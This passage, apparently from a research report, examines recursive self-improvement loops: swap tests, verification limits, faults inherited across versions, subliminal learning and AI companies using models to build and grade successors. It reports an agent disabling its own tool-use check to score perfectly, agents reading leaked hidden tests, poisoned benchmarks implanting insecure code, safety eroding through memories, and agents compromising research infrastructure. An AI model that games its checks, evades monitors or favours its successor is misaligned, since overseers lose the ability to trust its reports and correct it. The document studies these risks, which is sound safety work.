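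Researchers often run a related test that compares a loop that can revise its designer with one that can't. The Darwin Gödel Machine included this comparison, and the result is good evidence that letting the designer change helped over the whole run. But after the first few rounds, the two loops were editing different agents, so the test doesn't show that a later designer would improve the same agent more than the original would.

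An agent's own test score isn't a safe substitute for a swap test either, although the Darwin Gödel Machine uses it to choose which agents to build on. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites later work on self-modifying coding agents, which found that an agent's score can diverge from the performance of its descendants, the agents produced by its edits and by further edits to those agents. That work introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the descendants' performance to guide its search. This measure comes closer to showing how well an agent designs other agents, but it still isn't a swap test, because the descendants start from different agents.

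A few groups have run swap tests. The MetaRSI researchers, whose system also revises its own method of improvement, started with two copies of the same released system. With equal budgets and sealed data, the original designer added 4.9 points to one copy and the updated designer added 7.2 to the other. Lee and colleagues had their model design plans for the same tasks before and after one cycle of training. They report that training made it a better designer, even though they had trained it only to carry out tasks. STOP's developers also ran a swap test, with the mixed results described earlier.

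The main AIDE² run couldn't test whether the system got better at designing agents, because the same designer proposed every rewrite. Weco's engineers had built that designer, which used Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The rewritten agent got better at research, but it had not yet rewritten any agents itself.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore added a swap test, which they call an ignition test. They started from the agent discovered at step 47 and used either that agent or the human-built one as the designer. Each designer had three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent as designer and 0.782 with the human-built one. The average got close to its final level after about 20 steps with the discovered agent, compared with about 40 with the human-built one, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because there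 were few runs and they varied so much.

The final grades are also development scores, so luck will have inflated both. The inflation is probably similar because both designers had the same number of steps, which makes the difference between the grades more informative than either grade alone. Both grades are very close to the 0.778 that the original run reached. If little room for improvement remained, even a better designer could not have scored much higher. Starting from a system further from that level might show a clearer difference between the two designers.

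Even a clear win for the discovered agent wouldn't have shown whether the agent from step 47 designs better than the agent from step 1, because the test compared a discovered agent with a human-built one. The researchers say a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive, because it would need more runs and a full outside evaluation of the agent from each run.

### How often researchers run these tests

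*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* also includes a census of papers on a large preprint server whose title or abstract contained "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. The search covered papers up to 17 October 2026 and found 173, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. 114 of the 173 papers described a loop that the authors had run and evaluated, and in 90 of those 114 the authors called their own system an example of recursive self-improvement. The percentages below refer to those 90 papers.

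Most of the papers evaluated the final product in some way beyond the development tasks, but only 60% used tasks that had played no part in any selection, including the choice of which version to report. Only 22% audited two or more complete runs of the loop, and 73% either ran it once or didn't report how many times they ran it. Only 37% compared their loop with another method that had the same budget. Without that comparison, a gain might come from the extra computation alone.

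Half of the papers claimed that gains accumulated, and 60% of these papers audited the system at several points during the run. The evidence that the designer itself improved was much weaker. Of the 26 papers that claimed this, 23 reported some related comparison, and the proposed method performed better in 22 of them. But only four, including MetaRSI, STOP and the study by Lee and colleagues, compared an earlier designer with a later one using identical starting systems and matched budgets. Another three used identical starting systems but didn't state that the budgets matched, and seven compared a loop that could revise its designer with one that couldn't.

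These figures are themselves open to error because an AI assistant did the first pass of coding, reading each paper and proposing a value for every item. To check its work, a human coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 items. A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from the assistant, sided with the human on 174 of the 177 and with the assistant on 3, so the assistant had been wrong on about one in five of these 900 items.

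Its errors tended to make the product evaluations look better than they were. It recorded evaluation on unused tasks for 66% of the sampled papers, but the corrected figure was 41%. The researchers then clarified their rules and had the affected items coded again, but no human checked the individual codes for most of the papers outside the sample. The recorded rate for those papers was 64%, so the overall figure of 60% is probably too high. Of the sampled papers that called their own system recursive self-improvement, 45% had an evaluation on unused tasks and 14% had two audited runs.

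The count of 4 in 26 is more reliable because a separate coder examined all the designer comparisons without seeing the earlier codes. The researchers then defined identical starts more strictly, which ruled out two more comparisons that both codings had accepted, one of them from outside the 90 papers. The count describes what papers report, so a missing swap test doesn't mean the designer failed to improve. The search also missed similar work that doesn't use the search phrase. However, in a comparison set of 20 established studies, most of them from outside the search, eight claimed a better designer and only STOP compared designers from identical starts with equal budgets.

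### Can a program verify every improvement?

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that engineers cannot, in general, build an automatic gate that always recognizes a real improvement, no matter how many tasks, runs and independent graders they use. The paper treats an agent as a program and a gate as another program that reads the old agent and the new one, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the change. A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement and *complete* if it never rejects one that is.

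The proof takes a job at which the current bug-fixer fails and builds a new version that contains a copy of the gate. The new version first runs the gate on itself, which is possible because a standard theorem guarantees that programs can refer to their own code. If the gate accepts, the new version fails at the job too, and if the gate rejects, it succeeds. The gate is therefore either unsound, because it accepted a change that improves nothing, or incomplete, because it rejected a real improvement.

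The problem remains even when the task is easier. Moser and colleagues show that no program can always find an improvement on a list that contains some, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help if it must still be right at least two thirds of the time in every case. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome version harder for a designer to build, but it still exists, and a designer can gradually learn to predict a secret gate from its past decisions.

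The theorem rules out only a gate that is right about every possible program, and the program that defeats such a gate is highly artificial. It doesn't imply that real gates fail often. A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. A gate that accepts a change only with a valid proof of improvement, like the Gödel machine's, is also sound and more useful, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem covers only automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person. It doesn't show that people are reliable judges, and it leaves open what they can add.

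The guarantees return for a more limited question. If the gate scores each version by what it does within a fixed time, and considers only a fixed number of proposals, it can run every proposal up to the time limit and pick one that scores higher than the current version, if there is one. The self-referring version is no longer a problem, because the gate's full search takes longer than the time limit, and a version that ran the whole search inside itself would run out of time and score zero. Most practical loops have limits of this kind.

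But the gate's results are then correct only for the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which the limited score rises at every step while the true score falls. The first agent completes all ten jobs, but each slightly too slowly for the time limit, so its true score is 10 and its limited score is 0. The first update makes one job fast enough to count but makes the agent fail another job completely, which raises the limited score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. The agent now completes half as many jobs as it did at the start, although the gate was correct each time that the limited score had improved.

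The loss in this example occurs after the test's time limit, so using the same test more carefully would never reveal it. The example involves no noise, no biased judge and no designer trying to fool the gate. Occasional evaluations with a much longer limit would reveal the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend them as a routine part of improvement loops. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the designer learned when those longer evaluations took place.

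## Can faults pass from one version of a system to the next?

Each round of a self-improvement loop starts from the system the last round produced. Suppose the company's test server breaks for a week, so that every test run times out. The designer edits the bug-fixing agent's test hook to count a timeout as a pass so that the agent can keep working. Engineers later repair the server, but nobody changes the hook back. From then on, a patch that causes an endless loop also counts as passing.

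The logs now list these patches as successes, so the designer has no reason to look at the hook again. The designer may also make further changes based on this false record, such as deleting a slow check that no longer seems to catch anything. If the agent keeps a memory of past repairs, it stores the faulty patches there as examples to follow. Correcting the hook at that stage won't reverse these effects.

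If the designer works inside the harness it is editing, as in Self-Harness, a misleading instruction can also affect the next redesign directly. A gate that compares scores will tend to remove faults that lower the score, but not those that raise it or leave it unchanged.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes the classic case of a fault passing from one version of a system to the next. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a computer runs, and an existing compiler translates the source code of the next compiler. Thompson showed how an attacker could add two pieces of code to a compiler. The first inserts a back door when the compiler translates the program that handles logins. The second inserts both pieces when the compiler translates the source code of a new compiler. The attacker can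 then delete both pieces from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the tampered compiler produces another tampered compiler.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, ask what happens when a self-modifying coding agent takes the compiler's place. The two are alike in that the current version helps build the next one, so clean input doesn't guarantee a clean result. Even if the engineers give the bug-fixer a better set of bugs to practice on next month, the redesign will still rely on logs from the faulty hook.

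In other respects the comparison is too pessimistic. Thompson wrote his additions to copy themselves every time. A fault in a harness usually persists only because the loop carries files forward and nobody deletes it, and a later edit may remove it by accident. It is also easier to find, since the hook is a few lines of readable code, whereas Thompson's additions survive only in machine code. If the loop has changed only the harness, restoring a copy from before the fault removes it completely, though this requires having such a copy and knowing roughly when the fault appeared. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records which version produced which, and Zhang and colleagues count this among their safeguards.

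### A perfect score without a solution

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce invented tool use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool when the model's input grew very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it hadn't run any.

To detect invented tool use, the agent's code put markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent attempted three software repairs. It could earn up to one point per repair for avoiding invented tool use, and up to one more for using tools in every call.

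Over 150 rounds, one version reached an average score of 1.67 with real fixes, such as deleting claims about tools that had not run. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after two changes to the original agent. It had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker found no imitated markers even though the model still invented tool use. Zhang and colleagues call this *objective hacking*, which means raising the measured objective without solving the problem behind it.

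The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself, because objective hacking was more frequent when the agent could see them. They don't give rates for either condition, and the case they describe occurred with the functions hidden. Hiding the functions couldn't fully protect the check, because the check depended on markers written by code that the agent could edit.

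The edit that disabled the check looks like ordinary tidying. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which doesn't show whether the model meant to disable the check. Either way, the loop favors high-scoring versions as parents, so a version with a perfect score is likely to have descendants. They would inherit the disabled check and appear to be free of the original problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop could amplify misalignment over generations if its benchmark leaves out important properties, such as safety. They report no harmful or malicious behavior in the agents they generated.

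A weakness in a harness can also have no effect until a more capable model runs there. When Roesner and Kohno prepared Hyperagents for their own experiments, they found that the project's version history, in the agent's workspace, still contained the hidden tests and reference solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes retrieved them. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the leak, but the older models in their experiments on those coding tasks may never have used it.

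### Contaminated benchmarks

An outsider can put a fault into an agent without having access to it. If an agent edits itself to do better on a benchmark, whoever supplies the benchmark influences the edits. Roesner and Kohno tested whether a tampered benchmark could lead agents to write insecure code later, on ordinary tasks that gave them no reason to. They ran the test on Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which rewrites the instructions for its own coder.

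After several rounds of self-modification on the tampered benchmark, each agent attempted ten ordinary tasks three times each. The researchers then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep modifying itself on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of the 30 answers contained the security flaw.

| System and model | After the tampered benchmark (two runs) | After more rounds on a clean benchmark | After more rounds on a general security benchmark | After more rounds on a benchmark aimed at this flaw |
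|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Agents that had worked only with the clean benchmark never produced the flaw, so the tampering caused it. The middle columns resemble Thompson's result, since the flaw remained after the switch to clean material. Here, though, it remained because the new benchmarks put little or no pressure on the agent to remove it, not because anything reinserted it. Even the benchmark aimed at this flaw led only Hyperagents to delete the faulty instruction. SICA kept it in a milder form, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

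The contamination also failed in several cases. It did not work in the Darwin Gödel Machine until Roesner and Kohno altered that system. The original version instructs its designer to propose general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, which seems to have protected it by accident. Even after the alteration, agents based on gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no flawed answers. Sonnet did produce them in both of the other systems, so resistance depends on the harness as well as the model. Most of the other flaws that the researchers tried in early experiments did not take hold, though one later did, appearing in 15 to 43 of 48 answers. They ran each combination only once or twice. They also tampered with every task in the benchmark, so it is unclear whether a few bad tasks among many good ones would have the same effect.

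Review by other copies of the model gave little protection. In SICA, three model reviewers examine every proposed change, and they let the faulty instructions through. In the run with Sonnet, the designer identified the instruction as bad security practice and proposed a safer version. The reviewers replied only that the guidance should be simpler, and the faulty instruction stayed in. When the researchers added a security reviewer, it approved the fault in one round and rejected it in the next.

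### Does safe behavior last?

An agent can also become less safe without being attacked. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety before and after several kinds of self-modification. In one experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on software repairs and wrote down strategies for future use. Its refusal rate for requests for harmful programs was 99.4% without these notes and fell to 54.4% with them, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

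In another experiment, a loop spent 20 rounds improving a workflow on ordinary programming exercises, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer, which looked harmless and was much like a feature that the Darwin Gödel Machine discovered. But the combining step tended to select detailed programs, so it could choose working malicious code over an attempt that only printed a simulation of it.

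The clearest case of inheritance is a simulated customer-service agent that kept a memory of its conversations and ratings. Its behavior on ten test requests was stable for 60 rounds, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before the change, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned from this that refunds lead to good ratings, and applied that lesson to other customers. This is a single simulation, but it shows how one event can affect an agent's later behavior.

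Shao and colleagues also added a line describing the memories as references rather than rules. This raised the refusal rate of the agent with the repair notes from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

Notes also make the prompt longer, and long prompts can change a model's behavior, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the content of the notes caused the decline. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, separated the effect of content from that of length. They had agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. As a control, they replaced the experience with padding, which was extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser requests at the start, 51% with the experience and 38% with the padding. The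 other four models in this comparison followed the same pattern. On two sets of requests, experience raised the rate by 2.6 to 16 percentage points, while padding left it within 3.3 points of its starting value.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what the memories contain. A record of a successful task describes how to get things done but rarely includes an example of when to stop. Retrieving more memories made the agents less safe, and their safety didn't recover as they gained experience. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too.

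Some of the decline in safety comes from greater competence rather than weaker caution. The researchers read through cases where an agent became unsafe after retrieving a memory. In the household tests, they attributed 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, mainly to the memory correcting the format of the agent's output. The agent had apparently failed to carry out these harmful requests before because it wrote its commands incorrectly. These cases are just as harmful, but reminding the agent to be careful with old memories might not prevent them.

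*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with a twin that couldn't modify itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, and medical and financial records. The self-modifying agents could revise their instructions, memory or tools. These revisions were then frozen, and both twins faced later tasks. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default. That might be convenient for the user's own paperwork, but the tool exposes private information when the agent reuses it to write to someone else.

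The self-modifying agents had safety failures in 316 of 720 tests, and their unchanged twins had none. The researchers searched for such cases, revising each test up to five times to find a version where the changed agent failed and its twin stayed safe, so the result doesn't mean that self-modification makes an assistant fail 44% of the time. It shows that these failures exist and that an unchanged agent can avoid them. A fairer comparison counts every version of every test they tried. On that count, the self-modifying agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins in 833 (24%). Even this gap may be too large, because the search favoured tests where only the changed agent failed. The self-modifying agents also completed more of the 720 tasks, 47% against 36%.

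Faults in tools were the hardest to catch. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning before its output was released. The monitor stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools. If the fault is inside a tool, the model's reasoning about using it can look harmless.

### Traits that pass through training data

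Loops that train the model can pass faults on through its weights. Shao and colleagues tracked two Qwen models that trained on tasks the models had set for themselves. Their safety declined gradually over 200 steps, whereas the customer-service agent's collapsed suddenly. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell by roughly 25 percentage points over 500 steps of self-training in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

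Training can even pass on a trait that the data doesn't mention. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In another experiment, a teacher that gave malicious answers after training on insecure code passed some of this tendency to its student, again through filtered numbers. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

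A simplified calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then shift by a small amount *d*. Let *J* describe how each output changes with each weight, so that the teacher's outputs shift by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small training step of size η towards those outputs, measured by squared error, its own weights shift by

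*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

The overlap between the two shifts is

*d* · *s* = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's shift, and it moves partly towards it whenever the teacher's outputs on the training examples have changed at all. This holds whatever the examples are about, so imitating lists of numbers can bring the student's preferences among animals closer to the teacher's. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the same shift in its weights would affect its outputs differently.

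Subliminal learning is thus an effect of sameness, like self-preference and correlated errors, but it involves no judgment by either model. It also doesn't apply by itself to harness changes. Reading a note or running a tool doesn't train a model, so its weights don't change. When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, it didn't pick up the trait. A harness can still carry a fault from one version to the next, but the fault has to be in the meaning of the text or the behavior of the code, where a reader might find it.

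The two routes combine when a loop trains a model on work that the model produced under a changed harness. Multi-Agent Self-Supervision does this, and leaves the plan that guided the work out of the training data. Similarly, the teacher in the owl experiment got its preference from a prompt that the student never saw. If a plan gave the model an unwanted habit, removing the plan from the transcripts might not keep the habit out of the weights.

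### When would an agent keep its goals?

In all these cases, the agent changed in ways that nobody chose. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would protect its goals from such changes, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this argument is valid.

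In their model, every action can also change the agent's goal, represented by a utility function *u*, or its policy π, the rule it uses to choose actions. How the agent uses this power depends on how it calculates the value of an action. In the formulas below, E is the expected value, *V* is the value of everything that follows, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The subscript *t* marks the present utility function, and *t*+1 marks the utility function or policy the agent would have after the change.

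| Agent | Value of an action | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(π)] | Wants goals that are easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | E[*u*ₜ + γ*V*(π)] | Indifferent, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | E[*u*ₜ + γ*V*(πₜ₊₁)] | Avoids changes that its present goals count against |

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement because it judges the future by the goals it will have then. An ignorant agent judges by its present goals but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now even if it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to the replacement. A realistic agent also judges by its present goals, but it predicts that it would stop trying to win after the change, so it keeps its original utility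 function.

According to the main theorem, if an agent starts with a policy that is optimal by the realistic formula, every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to compute faster.

This result holds only if the agent always chooses the best action and knows exactly how each action would change it. Its utility function and its beliefs about the world must also not depend on the modifications. Language-model agents don't meet these conditions. The customer-service agent was closer to the ignorant type, because it stored a lesson about refunds without working out how that lesson would change its later decisions. Even a realistic agent might tamper with the evidence that its utility function receives, for example by altering the chess program to report a win. The removal of the markers in the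 Darwin Gödel Machine resembles this tampering more than a change of goals.

An agent that keeps its goals would also be harder to correct. Suppose engineers tell a realistic bug-fixer to close as many bug reports as possible, then notice that it closes reports without fixing anything. They would want to change its goal, but the agent would have a reason to resist, because the change would lead to fewer closed reports, which is a worse outcome by its current goal.

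## What is at stake when AI companies use models to build and grade their successors?

Most of the loops described so far edit a harness, and restoring an old copy of it undoes the damage. AI companies run a larger, looser loop in which models write code for training runs, carry out experiments and review other models' work to produce a new model with new weights. People still take part throughout, but they check a shrinking share of the work.

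### How much of the work models already do

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines of code, so it doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For example, if coding takes up half the time on a project and becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the old time, so it moves about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would only move twice as fast.

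Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that a strict bottleneck of this kind would also limit the amount of code. This is his own view, and others at METR disagree with his model. If every piece of code needed as much thought and testing as before, and that work had taken half the time, output could have doubled but not risen eightfold. So either coding had taken up most of the working day, or much of the new code gets less thought and testing. Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done otherwise, such as the more than 800 fixes for one class of errors that Claude shipped in April 2026.

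In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

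OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar kind of figure. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. The company also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

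### Where models also do the grading

Some of these measurements depend on models. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had done, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The index would be too high if the rater credited Claude with joint work, and too low if the records left out much of what agents do.

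Claude also judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. By this measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session with a mistake that neither the user nor Claude noticed would also count as a success.

Another test concerns research judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual move. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and the later Mythos Preview won 64%, or about 17 more.

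To check the judge for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good move. The judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't automatically choose the model's suggestion. But a judge with a modest bias would also choose the researcher's move when it was clearly better, and would give the model extra wins when the choice was close. Having people judge a sample of the same pairs would help measure this bias.

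A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it merges. In a retrospective test, this kind of review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful gain, since the checks at the time had missed those bugs. However, Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code, while Claude writes most of the new code. Lu and colleagues found that models tend to gain least from checking their own work, so the reviewer may catch a smaller share of the bugs that Claude writes.

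OpenAI has an AI classifier grade its agents, but leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, though over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

Models also work on the tests that evaluate them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said that its team had used early versions to debug the model's training and diagnose test results. That month, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an account of the model's tests and risks. The card says that staff, under time pressure, used the model to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation, and it acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it.

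### From a shared error to severe harm

Suppose a company asks a model to write a test of whether its successor admits its mistakes. The scoring code mistakenly records a pass when the successor gives no answer. Another copy of the model reviews the code and misses the error, perhaps because it makes the same assumption about what an empty answer means. The successor tends to give no answer when it has made a mistake, so it scores well. The company then lets it work longer with less supervision, and one of its jobs is to write tests for the next model.

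Five steps have to happen for this to end in severe harm. In the table, "observed" means companies have documented the step in their own work. "Partly observed" means they have documented some of it, or it has happened in experiments.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models write the next system | Observed | Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code, although people choose the goals |
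| Models test it | Partly observed | Models review code, grade sessions and debug evaluations, alongside people and fixed tests |
| Shared errors or preferences hide a fault | Partly observed | Experiments show this on short tasks, but not how often it happens inside companies |
| The fault reaches a more capable system | Partly observed | In experiments, flaws survived later rounds of self-modification and traits passed through training data, but not into a frontier successor |
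| People rely on the result, and severe harm follows | Conjectured | People do rely on these systems, but severe harm by this route is hypothetical |

Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control of the models. The company does not present this as a forecast, and it also considers a future in which models solve the problem themselves.

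The monitoring figures that accompanied Anthropic's index show how much people already depend on automated checks. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time. A monitor screens every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system checks the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Nobody could read all 100,000, so some filter is unavoidable. But if the filter has the same blind spot as the agents, the cases it misses won't reach a person.

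Code review is under similar pressure. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. The easiest way to relieve the bottleneck is to let the Claude reviewer do more of the reviewing, which would make the checker less independent of the writer.

It is tempting to dismiss the whole chain because it has five steps. If each had an even chance of following from the one before, a fault would get all the way through about 3% of the time. But that is the chance for a single fault, and a company makes a great many changes. Suppose each change had only a one in 100,000 chance of introducing a fault that went the whole way. Over 50,000 independent changes, the chance of at least one would be

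1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000 ≈ 39%

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The steps are also not independent, since the same misconception can both cause a fault and lead a reviewer to miss it.

### Innocent error or deliberate favor?

In the example, the slip went uncorrected by accident. A model might instead leave it in deliberately so that its successor would pass. In both cases, the record would show a faulty test with an approving review.

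Whether a model's grading errors are innocent or deliberate affects how well people can detect them. If people recheck a random 2% of the model's verdicts, they should find innocent errors at about the true rate. But a model that deliberately favored its successor might grade more carefully wherever it expected a check, and the sample would then understate the problem.

Evaluators could also describe the same system to a model in different ways, sometimes as its successor and sometimes as an unrelated system, and compare the verdicts. An honest mistake about empty answers should occur equally often under both descriptions, while deliberate favoritism should depend on whether the model believes it is testing its successor. A difference wouldn't prove intent, though, because labels alone shift some models' ratings.

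The evidence for the unintentional version is much stronger than for the deliberate one. Copies of a model miss the same errors, and models rate their own recent work too highly, but neither result shows that a model has plans for its successor. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues gives a reason why an agent might want future versions to share its goals, but only under conditions that today's models don't meet. Companies do assess the deliberate version. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy.

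### The case for doubt

There are good reasons to think that the loop is still far from closed. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. They have used that power. After the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. In August, new security rules for its Astra model cut the computing power going to models of that class by 59.2% in a week. (Other models took up about 85% of what was freed, so the research shifted more than it slowed.)

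The most impressive example of AI-led research at Anthropic also depended on people. The company gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, despite the high score in development.

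Outside tests are another safeguard. For each new Claude model, Anthropic measures how much it can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview. Code that breaks the fixed correctness checks fails, regardless of how Claude would rate it. Tests like this make shared errors hard to miss on tasks that a program can check. They offer less protection for honesty or caution, where the judge is more often a model.

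Sceptics also doubt that AI is speeding up AI research enough to matter. Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. The card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. That same month, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops weren't yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

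The newest evidence somewhat weakens the sceptics' case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On its main measurement, an index that combines benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

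METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This is consistent with the finding in the Opus 5.5 card. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, which is still short of a doubling.

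The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ones, and is 1.4 when all developers' models are included. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and may exaggerate progress on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff put their own productivity at up to 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

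Even a solid doubling wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. Suppose each new model makes research *m* times as fast as the last one did, and each further step of the same size takes *h* times as much research. Each step then takes *h*/*m* times as long as the one before. With *m* = 1.3 and *h* = 1.5, each step takes about 15% longer, and progress slows unless the company adds people or computers. With the two numbers reversed, each step takes about 13% less time, and progress speeds up without those additions. One observed doubling is consistent with either case. METR saw no significant bottleneck to progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

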